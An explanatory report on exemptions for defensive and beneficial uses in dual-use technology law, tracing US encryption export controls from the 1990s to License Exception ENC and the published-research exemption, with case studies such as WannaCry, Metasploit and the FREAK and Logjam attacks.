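# Carve-outs for defensive and beneficial uses in dual-use technology law

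## What a carve-out is and how dual-use rules work

Governments restrict technology that can do serious harm, such as software for breaking into computers or cultures of deadly viruses. Most of these laws also contain carve-outs, or exemptions, which release a person, an item, a purpose or an activity from a rule that would otherwise apply. For example, a carve-out may allow a vaccine maker to grow the virus, or a security firm to use the break-in software on a client who has agreed to it. Lawmakers need carve-outs because the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and seriously harmful uses, often in a single object.

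The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 shows how close the two uses can be. WannaCry was ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), and it spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 or more cancelled appointments, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. WannaCry got into machines with EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software). A hacking group called the Shadow Brokers had already published EternalBlue in a cache of tools allegedly from the US National Security Agency.

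That same month, volunteers added their re-creation of EternalBlue to Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing networks. Rapid7 (2017), the company that sponsors Metasploit, said the module lets an organization test whether the attack would work on its own machines. The module carries no ransomware and does not spread by itself, but it does break into machines, and anyone can download it. eWeek, a trade publication, noted a long-standing complaint that Metasploit also helps malicious hackers.

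A flat ban on exploit code would take the module away from the hospital's tester but do much less to hinder the people behind WannaCry, who already had EternalBlue. The defenders' work did carry some risk. While re-creating the exploit, one developer posted a recording of the network traffic it produces. RiskSense, the developers' employer, took the recording down but could not rule out that the attackers had copied from the recording. Rapid7 knows of no code from the module itself in WannaCry.

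Permission to test a system also does not ensure that its flaws get fixed. The National Audit Office found that the health service's IT body had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack and that none had passed. The inspectors had no power to make the trusts fix the problems.

### The forms a carve-out can take

"Dual use" has a narrower official meaning in US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, defines a dual-use item in its regulation *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* as one with civil applications as well as applications related to terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. Crimes such as extorting a hospital don't fit neatly into that list, so the wider sense, any technology with both legitimate and seriously harmful uses, suits criminal law, biology rules and AI law better.

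Drafters who want to let the hospital's tester through have six main ways to do it:

- An exclusion from a definition narrows the rule itself, so that the favored activity never falls under it. US controls on technology for hacking tools, for example, leave out "vulnerability disclosure" (roughly, telling the people responsible for a piece of software about a flaw in it).
- A license exception is a standing permission in US export law to ship a controlled item without an individual license, if the exporter meets stated conditions. One of them lets American firms send network-testing tools to foreign hospitals.
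- A defense at trial leaves the act a crime on its face and gives the accused a ground for acquittal. Guinchard, a legal scholar, proposes a public-interest defense for security researchers charged with computer crimes.
- A safe harbor is a promise of no legal liability for conduct that meets stated conditions. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made such a promise to companies that share data about attacks.
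- A waiver lets an official set a rule aside in a particular case. When the US government paused funding for some risky virus experiments in 2014, the head of a funding agency could still release a study that public health urgently needed.
- A national-security exclusion takes a government's own military, intelligence or security activity outside a law. The EU's AI Act has one for AI systems that serve only those ends.

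Governments also release people from a rule informally, by not enforcing it. In May 2025 the Bureau announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide controls on exports of advanced AI technology. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reports that the rule is still on the books but the Bureau does not enforce it. An exporter who relies on this has much less protection than a waiver would give, because the regulations have not changed.

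Some carve-outs depend on the end user, the person or body that finally receives and uses the item. Others use a purpose test, under which the same act can be lawful or criminal depending on why someone does it. Export law relies heavily on lists of buyers, probably because identities are generally easier to check than motives.

### Who has to show the purpose, and when

With an ordinary export license, the government reviews the export before it happens. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the procedure for dual-use goods. The Commerce Department has nine days to act on an application or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, all of which may review it. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection. Disputes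 go through three levels of interagency committee within 90 days and can end with the President.

A license exception lets an exporter ship without an official first assessing the buyer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions*, anyone who uses an exception certifies, by using it, that the export meets the conditions. The exporter enters a code on any shipping declaration the law requires and keeps records. The Bureau can still stop a shipment in transit, order its return, or withdraw the exception without notice.

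A carve-out can greatly reduce the volume of prior review. Between 2010 and 2018, annual license applications at the State and Commerce Departments fell by nearly a third, from 104,133 to 71,294. The Congressional Research Service links the fall to a new license exception for low-risk countries, introduced while the government was moving many items from State's list to Commerce's.

An exclusion from a definition goes further still. When a control entry excludes vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who sends technical details of a flaw to a foreign software maker does not need to apply for a license or certify that an exception applies. This is much more convenient for honest researchers, but it also leaves the government with no record to check if the "disclosure" was a cover for selling an attack.

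When the carve-out is a defense at trial, the check comes only after the researcher has done the work and risked arrest. The researcher then usually has to raise the defense and offer some evidence for it. Guinchard still thinks a trial is the best place to decide the question, because a defense lets the court weigh whether the research was necessary and proportionate. Guinchard argues that this is what security specialists really disagree about, and that the legal line between authorized and unauthorized access hides it. This is a good argument about courts, but it offers less to someone who is deciding whether to probe a system and wants to know beforehand whether the law allows it.

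Prior review is only as strict as the reviewers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* counts over 2,100 licenses that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that face extra license requirements. It counts 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The Bureau published these figures to flatter its new leadership, but the drop from roughly 130 licenses a quarter to five is hard to explain by any change in the wording of the law.

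### The bodies of law

Two US departments share most export licensing. The State Department controls weapons and defense services, which it lists on the US Munitions List. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), companies must register every year before they can apply for a license. A license lasts four years unless the exporter ships the full authorized amount sooner, and the company keeps its records for five years after it ends. Officials may check a buyer before granting the license, and embassy staff visit some buyers after delivery. The munitions rules also have exemptions, including one for Canada and one for authorized users in Britain and Australia.

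The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of dual-use goods and some military ones. These appear on the Commerce Control List, each with a classification number and a reason for control. The Bureau can also refuse a license for an unlisted item that is going to a military user or a weapons program. Sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States.

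The statute behind the Commerce controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no sunset, a date on which a provision expires unless lawmakers renew it. Its predecessor had one and last expired in 2001, but presidents kept the controls in force for 17 more years under emergency powers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Many of the Commerce entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. It succeeded CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. Each government writes the agreed changes into its own law and decides who may buy; Wassenaar itself issues no licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), for example, wrote the 2017 meeting's decisions into U.S. rules in October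 2018.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and has about 190 member states. It uses a purpose test, banning germs and toxins only in types and quantities that peaceful or protective work cannot justify. It has no inspectorate to apply the test. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, verification has proved hard to design partly because any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. Members can exchange declarations about their laboratories and complain to the UN Security Council.

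Rules attached to research funding work like a contract. A government agency that funds biology research can require a laboratory to submit risky experiments for review, and the main penalty for a breach is loss of the funding. These rules may not cover a privately funded laboratory.

Wiretap law makes it a crime to intercept other people's communications, with exceptions for consent, court orders and, in the United States, a network provider protecting its own property. A separate US law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, set up a special court to approve spying on foreign powers and their agents inside the country. Its Section 702, added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Congress set an expiry date for the section and has renewed it several times.

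### Five questions to put to any carve-out

Rules this different can be compared only by asking the same questions about each. The license exception for security tools is a convenient first example. Its text is in *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Question | Answer for ACE |
|---|---|
| Who or what does it release? | Listed hacking and network-surveillance items, for most buyers in most countries. Banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies get more generous terms. |
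| Who decides? | The exporter, by certifying its own compliance. |
| What limits and reports apply? | No sales to the most heavily embargoed countries, and few to governments in other countries of concern. The exporter keeps records. |
| When does it expire? | On no fixed date, but the Bureau can withdraw it without notice. |
| What does misuse cost? | Up to $1 million, 20 years in prison or both for each criminal violation. Civil fines run to $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. |

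ACE treats a hospital run by a foreign government as a hospital, not as a government buyer. Medical institutions can therefore receive intrusion-testing tools even in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, though not the network-surveillance equipment that the exception covers elsewhere. Besides limiting who can buy, the exception has a purpose test. Exporters don't have to prove that the buyer's motives are good, but they lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

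### Two opposite errors

A carve-out can release someone who means harm, or it can leave a legitimate user under the ban.

An example of the first error involves Brute Ratel, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, whose seller checks customers before granting a license. *Abuse of Legitimate Security Tools and Health Sector Cybersecurity* (2022), a briefing from the US Department of Health and Human Services, quotes a security executive as saying that former members of the Conti ransomware gang set up fake US companies to pass the check. The check was a private company's rule, not a law, but any legal exemption that depends on the buyer's identity has the same weakness.

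Harmful use does not always mean that the exemption was too wide. Fortra sells a similar tool, Cobalt Strike, and also vets its buyers. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware associated with "cracked" copies, which criminals had stolen and altered, to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in more than 19 countries. Microsoft says that attackers with such a copy hijacked over 80% of the Irish health service's IT system in 2021. Stricter vetting would not have stopped people who used stolen copies. Later enforcement seems to have helped more. In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector group to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. Fortra later reported that the number of unauthorized copies it could observe had fallen by 80% in two years, though its own count leaves out undetected copies.

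Keeping out impostors tends to conflict with giving legitimate buyers quick access. If the government reviews every sale of a testing tool, hospitals have to wait along with the impostors. If sellers certify themselves, hospitals get the tool immediately, but so does the occasional shell company.

Users who are wrongly blocked are much harder to count than users who are wrongly allowed. A ransomware attack makes the news, but a test that a hospital never ran because its supplier feared the export rules goes unrecorded. Wrongful blocks show up mainly in complaints and later amendments to the rules. Because security companies objected, the United States returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to negotiate narrower wording for hacking tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the United States also eased its encryption controls, first for banks and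 then, in 1998, for insurers and health users.

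## Encryption exports: exemptions for banks and other approved buyers

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the US State Department treated most of it as a munition and generally let companies export commercial products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The Congressional Research Service records that banks and foreign subsidiaries under US control could still receive some stronger software. Over the next four years officials turned these exceptions into published exemptions, added more kinds of buyer, and eventually exempted almost everyone except foreign governments and buyers in a few embargoed countries.

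### Key length and spare keys

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. An attacker with no better method can try every possible key, which is called a brute-force search. Adding one bit doubles the number of keys to try, because each old key can now end in either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values.

| Key length | Possible keys | Length of search, compared with 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
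| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 1 |
| 56 bits | about 72,000 trillion | 65,536 times |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 3 × 10²⁶ times |

In January 1997 it took 3.5 hours to break a 40-bit key, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The same equipment would have needed about 26 years to break a 56-bit key, but attackers could buy more equipment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed in 1998 that a 56-bit key could be broken for less than $250,000, and a search using nearly 100,000 networked PCs cut the time to 22 hours and 15 minutes. At that speed, breaking a 128-bit key would take more than ten billion billion years. A 128-bit key therefore kept out even intelligence agencies if they had to rely on brute force, while a 56-bit key kept out only people without much money and a 40-bit key kept out almost nobody.

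The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption only if it came with key recovery. Under key recovery, a third party called the recovery agent holds a spare key and gives it to officials with legal authority to request it. The user does not have to cooperate, or even know. Companies had their own reasons to want spare keys for stored files, since an employee can lose a key or leave with it. They had much less reason to want them for messages in transit, which the sender can send again.

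The United States did not limit encryption within its borders. But most companies did not want to build separate products for Americans and foreigners, so the export rules also influenced what Americans could buy.

### 56 bits in return for a promise

In December 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The terms are in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). (The bureau changed its name to the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002.) Exporters now needed a Commerce license for every country except Canada, unless they fitted one of three exemptions:

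- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could be freed from the special encryption controls after a single review, which might take only seven days.
- Products with key recovery could use keys of any length, after a review and once the bureau had approved a recovery agent. This was License Exception KMI, for "key management infrastructure".
- Products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery could use the same exception for two years, if the maker filed a satisfactory plan to build or sell recoverable products.

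License Exception KMI did not cover Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Every later exemption of the period also excluded these seven countries.

To qualify for the 56-bit exemption, a maker had to be developing a different product with key recovery, a condition unrelated to the risk of exporting the 56-bit product. The government was using the exemption as an incentive to develop key recovery. Exporters had to renew the exemption every six months by meeting the milestones in their own plans, and the arrangement was to end on December 31, 1998. The bureau estimated that the paperwork would take 40 hours for each plan and eight for each progress report. After the deadline, exporters who had accepted the deal could continue supporting their 56-bit customers and could sell them more copies under a license.

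For encryption exports, President Clinton also stopped Commerce from considering, as it normally would, whether foreign buyers could get a similar product elsewhere. He determined that these exports could do harm even if similar products were available elsewhere, and that arguing about the facts in public or in court might reveal secrets. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) acknowledged that several of the 45 parties who commented on the rule objected to this change or to the six-month renewals.

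### Banks first

The next exemption came in May 1997, when the Commerce Department announced that it would license software designed for financial transactions, such as home banking programs, with keys of any length and no key recovery. Banks could also get strong general-purpose encryption products for dealings with each other, but only for two years and only from makers that had committed to developing versions with key recovery. Both kinds of product needed a one-time review.

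The department reasoned that the law already required banks to keep records, and that banks had consistently given transaction details to investigators who made a lawful request. The police don't need a spare key to a bank's messages if they can ask the bank. This is the best-reasoned exemption in the series because it relies on a trait of the buyer that substitutes for the missing safeguard.

In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration stopped requiring a commitment to build recoverable products. Exporters could ship general-purpose, non-voice encryption of any strength to banks and other financial institutions in 45 listed countries, and to their branches nearly anywhere. A bank could use it for its own financial business and for dealing with customers, but could not let customers use it to communicate with each other.

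Officials from five departments drew up the country list, and one of their chief criteria was whether a country took an active part in laws and treaties against money laundering, according to RFE/RL's *East/West* (1998), a report by the US-funded broadcaster. That fits the reason for the exemption, since investigators can only get records from a bank that has to keep them. The results were still rather strange. Anguilla and the Seychelles were on the list and Mexico was not. A Swiss bank could use the software in its Prague branch, while anyone selling the same software to a Czech bank needed a license. (The bureau added the Czech Republic that December.)

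Exporters could still get licenses to sell to buyers who were not on the list. Under Secretary of Commerce William Reinsch told Congress that the department had received over 1,000 applications in eight months and rejected none, RFE/RL reported. Exporters probably didn't apply for their most doubtful customers, so the figures don't prove that every buyer would have been approved. But when exporters did apply, the requirement seems to have delayed sales and created a record of them without blocking them.

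### Insurers, hospitals, shops and subsidiaries

On December 31, 1998 the government created License Exception ENC, short for "encryption commodities and software", and moved the bank provisions into it. The rule, published in the Federal Register (1998), kept the technical review for new products. What an exporter could ship after that depended on the buyer:

| Buyer | What it could receive | Where | Reports |
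|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Keys up to 56 bits | Everywhere but the seven countries | Military and government buyers of products not sold on the mass market |
| Subsidiaries of US companies | Any key length, including source code and know-how, for internal use | Everywhere but the seven | None |
| Banks and insurers | Any key length, for financial communications, not voice | 46 listed countries (now counting the United States), and branches elsewhere except in the seven | None |
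| Health and medical bodies | Any key length, for health transactions | The listed countries | Every buyer |
| Online merchants | Any key length, for buying and selling | The listed countries | Every buyer |

Exporters sent in the reports, with names and addresses, by February 1 and August 1 each year.

The definitions largely determined which buyers qualified. The preliminary wording reproduced in FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* defined an insurer as a company whose main business was insurance and which was supervised by an insurance regulator. It defined a health body as one whose primary purpose was the lawful provision of health services. The exemption left out foreign drug makers, biochemical firms and military medical services, presumably because of worries about chemical and biological weapons. It also left out foreign governments acting as online merchants and foreign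 merchants that made and distributed weapons.

Online merchants faced the most detailed purpose test. They could use strong encryption to take an order or book an airline ticket, but not for general messaging, remote computing or joint engineering research. Officials could hardly monitor how every foreign merchant used its software, so they looked at the product's design. They asked exporters to explain, among other things, how the product would stop customers from communicating with each other using encryption stronger than 56 bits.

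An online shop keeps records of its sales, but it usually has no regulator like a bank's and no long history of answering investigators, so the reason for exempting banks applies much less to shops. Like banks, however, shops and hospitals needed to keep customers' details private on the internet.

The same rule ended most of the 1996 bargain. Makers of 56-bit products no longer had to file plans for key recovery, and makers of recoverable products no longer had to name an agent. The government also began to favor products that were "recoverable" in a looser sense, including those that let a company's network administrator, rather than an outside agent, give the police access to the unscrambled data.

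### Certificates that switched on strong encryption

The bank exemption raised a practical problem. A bank in Frankfurt could install strong encryption, but its customers used ordinary export browsers, which were limited to 40 bits. Netscape and Microsoft both announced a solution on June 24, 1997. Microsoft (1997) described the steps:

1. A customer abroad opens the bank's website in an export browser.
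2. The browser checks whether the bank's server holds a special digital certificate (a file, signed by an issuer the browser trusts, that identifies the site).
3. If the certificate is there, browser and server encrypt the session with a 128-bit key.
4. If it isn't, they use the strongest encryption otherwise available to both, generally 40 bits.

Customers abroad all got the same browser and didn't have to do or prove anything. The strength of the encryption depended on who ran the server they connected to. Netscape had approval to supply its strong-encryption server software to certified banks (Netscape, 1997). A private company, VeriSign, issued the certificates and so did much of the everyday work of applying the export rule. InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates* reported that in 1999 VeriSign won permission to sell them to merchants, insurers, health organizations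 and US companies' overseas subsidiaries too.

VeriSign charged $895 a year for a special certificate and $349 for a regular one, according to Cook (1999), an employee of the software firm C2Net who posted the prices to a cryptography mailing list. Competitors couldn't easily undercut VeriSign, because the special certificates only worked if the issuer's own "root" certificate was already installed in the browser. They also expired every year, so a site that relied on them was exposed to any change in the rules. C2Net sold an alternative, which gave Cook a motive to stress the drawbacks.

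The larger weakness, from the government's point of view, was that every export browser had to include the 128-bit code so that a certificate could activate it. The exemption for banks therefore put the controlled technology on the computers of people who were not exempt. Cook mentions a program called Fortify that patched export copies of Netscape so that they used strong encryption generally.

### Any key length for most buyers

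In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced the country list and the separate exemptions for banks, health bodies and merchants with a single exemption. Exporters could now send products of any key length to any non-government buyer outside the seven countries, after a technical review. If the bureau had a complete application and raised no objection within 30 days, the exporter could ship.

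"Retail" products could also go to foreign governments. To count as retail, a product had to be widely available, work without much help from the supplier, and have encryption that was hard for the user to change. It could not be customized or be heavy-duty network equipment.

Other sales to governments still required a license, so it now mattered which buyers counted as governments. The definition covered ministries, local authorities, state research institutes, state-owned arms makers and international governmental organizations, but not utilities, banks, schools or civilian hospitals, even though many countries run these publicly. Officials said they might look favorably on license applications for civil uses such as taxes and pensions.

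This restriction was hard to enforce online. A company offering non-retail encryption for download had to check that the downloader's computer did not have a foreign government address, such as one ending in ".mil", and every downloader had to declare that the software was not for a government. An official could get past both checks by using a private internet account and lying on the declaration.

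Exporters generally had to report direct buyers and quantities twice a year, but they did not have to report free downloads, retail sales to individual consumers, sales to US subsidiaries or exports for US banks' operations. Published source code needed only a notice to the bureau. In October 2000 the government dropped the distinction between government and private buyers for exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, and generally dropped the 30-day wait for those exports, the Congressional Research Service reports.

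### Strong encryption abroad, and weak encryption left behind

Many foreigners had not waited, because they could download strong software from the internet or buy it from companies outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1997 survey that found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and a 1999 George Washington University study that found over 800 from 35 countries. Only about 167 of the 800 were confirmed as strong, so the larger number somewhat overstates the competition, although a buyer needed only one strong product. American firms also found ways around the export rules. In 1998 Network Associates, which owned the encryption program PGP, had a Swiss company write its own version from a printed book, which the rules did not cover.

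Web servers in the 1990s had to support weak "export-grade" encryption so that foreign browsers could connect. Many still accepted it in 2015, after the rules that had produced it were gone, and that year researchers found two ways to exploit this. Both attacks targeted the public keys that a browser and a site use to agree on a secret key for the session. Export-grade public keys had at most 512 bits. They were easier to break than 128-bit secret keys, despite being longer, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts on a public key instead of trying every value.

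In the FREAK attack, an attacker who controls part of the connection exploits a bug that makes the browser accept an export-grade key it never requested. The CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that the attacker can then factor the weak key and read the traffic. According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), when researchers announced the flaw on March 3, 2015, 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade encryption, as did 9.6% of HTTPS sites in the million most popular domains.

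The second attack, Logjam, used a flaw in the security protocol itself. The attacker alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption. The server signs its weak reply, but the signature does not cover the grade of encryption, so the attacker can pass the reply off as a normal one. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 8.4% of secure sites in the top million were vulnerable in early 2015. Most of the vulnerable sites shared the same few numbers in their settings. After a week of preparation for one such number, the team could break a connection in about 70 seconds.

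These figures count exposed sites rather than victims. Browser makers patched the bug behind FREAK and began to refuse the short keys that Logjam relied on. Even so, the export rules had put people at risk whom they were never aimed at, including Americans using American websites. Giving different buyers different strengths of encryption creates this risk because the software has to support both grades, and an attacker may find a way to move someone from the strong grade to the weak one.

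### How License Exception ENC works now

ENC is still in force and does not include key recovery. In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted License Exception KMI as obsolete. In 2010 it also ended the 30-day wait for less sensitive products, so their makers could register and ship immediately.

The current text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, excludes the most heavily embargoed countries. For other destinations, it has three tiers, known by their paragraph numbers.

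The lowest tier, (b)(1), covers products such as wireless networking equipment, some disk encryption, and many consumer and mobile apps (Thompson Hine, *Annual and Semi-Annual Encryption Reports Due to BIS by February 1, 2024*, 2024). Exporters can classify these products themselves, ship them, and include them in a report due each February 1. If an exporter instead gets an official classification from the Bureau, it does not have to report that product annually. Most mass-market products have also been exempt from annual reporting since March 2021, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Reminder*.

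Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, *License Exception ENC*, exporters must submit a classification request for products in the middle tier, (b)(3), such as encryption chips and toolkits. They can then ship immediately to a list of favored countries, and to other countries 30 days after submitting the request.

The strictest tier, (b)(2), requires a classification request, a 30-day wait and sales reports twice a year. Who can buy depends on the product, as a table published by the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out:

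| Product in tier (b)(2) | In favored countries | In other countries that are not embargoed |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale network equipment | Any buyer | Private buyers and "less sensitive" government bodies |
| Source code, custom products, network-penetration tools | Any buyer | Private buyers only |
| Code-breaking products | Private buyers only | Private buyers only |
| Products that let customers insert their own encryption | Any buyer | Nobody |

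Everyone else needs a license. Suspicion of government buyers makes sense for code-breaking products and penetration tools, since governments are the most likely to use them for spying. Products that only protect data raise an older concern, that American intelligence agencies will find it harder to eavesdrop. The biggest change since 1996 is that the exporter, rather than a government reviewer, now makes the first decision for most consumer software.

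### Why the exemptions grew

Commercial interests seem to explain the order in which officials exempted buyers from the export controls. Banks, insurers, hospitals and online shops all had customers who would not send account numbers or medical details over a connection with 40-bit encryption, and officials said openly that they wanted to promote electronic commerce.

The government gave up on key recovery because the policy had largely failed to achieve its own aims. According to the Congressional Research Service, Commerce Secretary William Daley said in 1998 that the administration's encryption policy was right but its implementation was a failure. Some companies built products with spare keys, but businesses objected to the government having a say in who held them, and American exporters doubted that foreigners would buy a product that the US government could unlock. Once officials stopped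 expecting makers to deliver key recovery, they had no reason to reward them for promising it.

Foreign competition was probably the main cause of the final, general release. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated in 1998 that existing policy would cost the US economy $35 to $96 billion by 2002. That estimate is a poor guide to the size of the loss because the range is wide and includes indirect effects throughout the economy. The government's conduct is better evidence that competition mattered. In 1996 it refused to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised that if the European Union freed its internal encryption trade, the United States would act to protect its exporters. Within the year, the bureau loosened the rules for exports to EU members.

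Congress was also pressing to relax the controls. In 1999, a House bill to do so had 257 co-sponsors, well over half the chamber. Committees friendly to the intelligence agencies rewrote it to be stricter, and it never reached a vote, but the White House announced its new policy less than two months after the last committee finished with the bill.

Court challenges explain the generous treatment of published source code better than they explain the right to sell a finished product to a foreign company. The exemptions for banks, insurers and shops came before May 1999, when a federal appeals court held that the controls on source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The September announcement followed that ruling by four months, but other courts had upheld the controls.

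Law enforcement officials opposed most of this. They argued that few people were using strong foreign products yet, and that export controls could limit their spread until a new generation with key recovery replaced them. They did not deny that such products existed or that encryption protects honest people. But they warned that if strong encryption without spare keys became the default, drug cartels, terrorists and child pornographers would get it without having to look for it, and a court order to intercept their messages would yield nothing readable. In September 1997 FBI Director Louis Freeh went further and told senators that American manufacturers should have to build key recovery into products sold at home.

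The point about defaults is serious. A careful criminal could always have downloaded PGP, but many criminals are careless and use whatever comes with the computer. The officials could also fairly say that the original justification for the exemption did not cover its expansion. Banks got strong encryption because they keep records and answer court orders. Individuals who encrypt private messages do neither, but after January 2000 they could have the same encryption as a bank.

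The case was weakened by the fact that honest users depend on defaults too, and 40-bit encryption exposed far more of them to thieves than were ever wiretapped. The administration tried to make up for the police's loss by sending Congress a bill along with the 1999 relaxation. The bill would have given the FBI $80 million over four years for a technical center to deal with encrypted evidence, but no member introduced it in that Congress.

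## Exemptions for published research and source code

US export controls generally don't apply to information that is already public, or to research results that the researchers are free to publish. Scientists and programmers who give their work away rely on this exemption, which is broader than License Exception ENC, the exception for companies that sell encryption. For most of the 1990s, the government refused to extend the broader exemption to encryption software, and three Americans challenged the refusal in court.

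### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from US universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences. It concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

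The Reagan administration set a policy that still shapes the export rules. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research, the agency must classify it, and must consider whether to do so before it awards the grant. Agencies may not restrict unclassified work "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

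Under this policy, an agency that wants secrecy has to say so early, while a scientist can still turn down the money. But the exception for statutes leaves a good deal of room for restrictions, since export controls also rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

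The Commerce Department's export rules do not cover unclassified technology or software once anyone can get it, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website, and pass it on freely (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). The exclusion also applies to a manuscript submitted to a journal, if the author intends the contents to become public on acceptance. Guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) confirmed that an author needs no license to send such a paper to the editors of a foreign journal.

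The other exclusion, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers results before anyone has written them up. Without it, a professor might need a license to discuss a finding with a foreign student, since the conversation can count as an export. The exclusion applies only to what the research produces, so controlled know-how that a company gives a laboratory for an experiment generally stays controlled.

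### What ends the protection

Researchers keep the exemption only while they are free to publish. Some kinds of review before publication are compatible with that freedom:

| Restriction on publishing | Is the work still exempt? |
|---|---|
| A sponsor checks the paper for patentable inventions and delays it briefly | Yes |
| A sponsor checks that the paper doesn't reveal confidential information it supplied | Yes |
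| A sponsor can decide to withhold the results | No |
| A federal agency reviews papers by its own scientists | Yes |
| Researchers voluntarily submit a paper to US government review | Yes, once they release it in line with the review |
| Researchers choose to keep some results proprietary | Not for those results |

The University of California Office of the President tells its researchers that the exemption depends mainly on the "actual and intended openness" of the results. A laboratory that signs a contract giving its sponsor a veto over publication can therefore lose the exemption even if the sponsor never uses it. The work qualifies again once the restrictions expire or the sponsor lifts them.

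The exemption for published research applies regardless of how dangerous the results are. If a team publishes its work but withholds the most dangerous page, that page may fall under the export rules, even though publishing it would have made it exempt. Withholding the page may still be the right choice, and the team may not need a license if it never sends the page abroad or shows it to a foreign colleague.

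### Why encryption was different

According to Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, the National Security Agency tried to stop all federal grants for cryptology research in 1975. In the mid-1990s the State Department's rules had nine exceptions for encryption products, including those for cash machines and pay television, but none for software that foreigners could easily get overseas or online. The department did exempt "technical data" in the public domain, but its lawyers argued that encryption software was not technical data.

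When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, he kept this distinction by not applying Commerce's exclusions for published information and fundamental research to encryption software. His stated reason, still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, was that the government controls such software because it can encrypt, regardless of any ideas it may also convey.

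The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a brief by the government's lawyers, treats exporting source code as more like shipping a machine than describing one. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The lawyers pointed out that compiling can take seconds, that the user doesn't need to understand the code, and that computers can run some languages directly from the source.

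The Commerce Department similarly now keeps export controls on files posted online that are ready to use in a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver, even though anyone can download them.

### The book and the disk

The argument had a weak point, because people can also print source code on paper. In February 1994, Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, which contains many pages of encryption code. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

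Karn sued and lost. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled on three claims:

- Karn argued that the department's decision was arbitrary. Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive puts on the munitions list.
- Karn argued that the control violated his freedom of speech. Richey assumed that the First Amendment protected the code, but found that the government wanted to stop the spread of encryption, not of ideas. The control therefore only had to serve an important interest without restricting speech more than necessary, and Richey held that it did.
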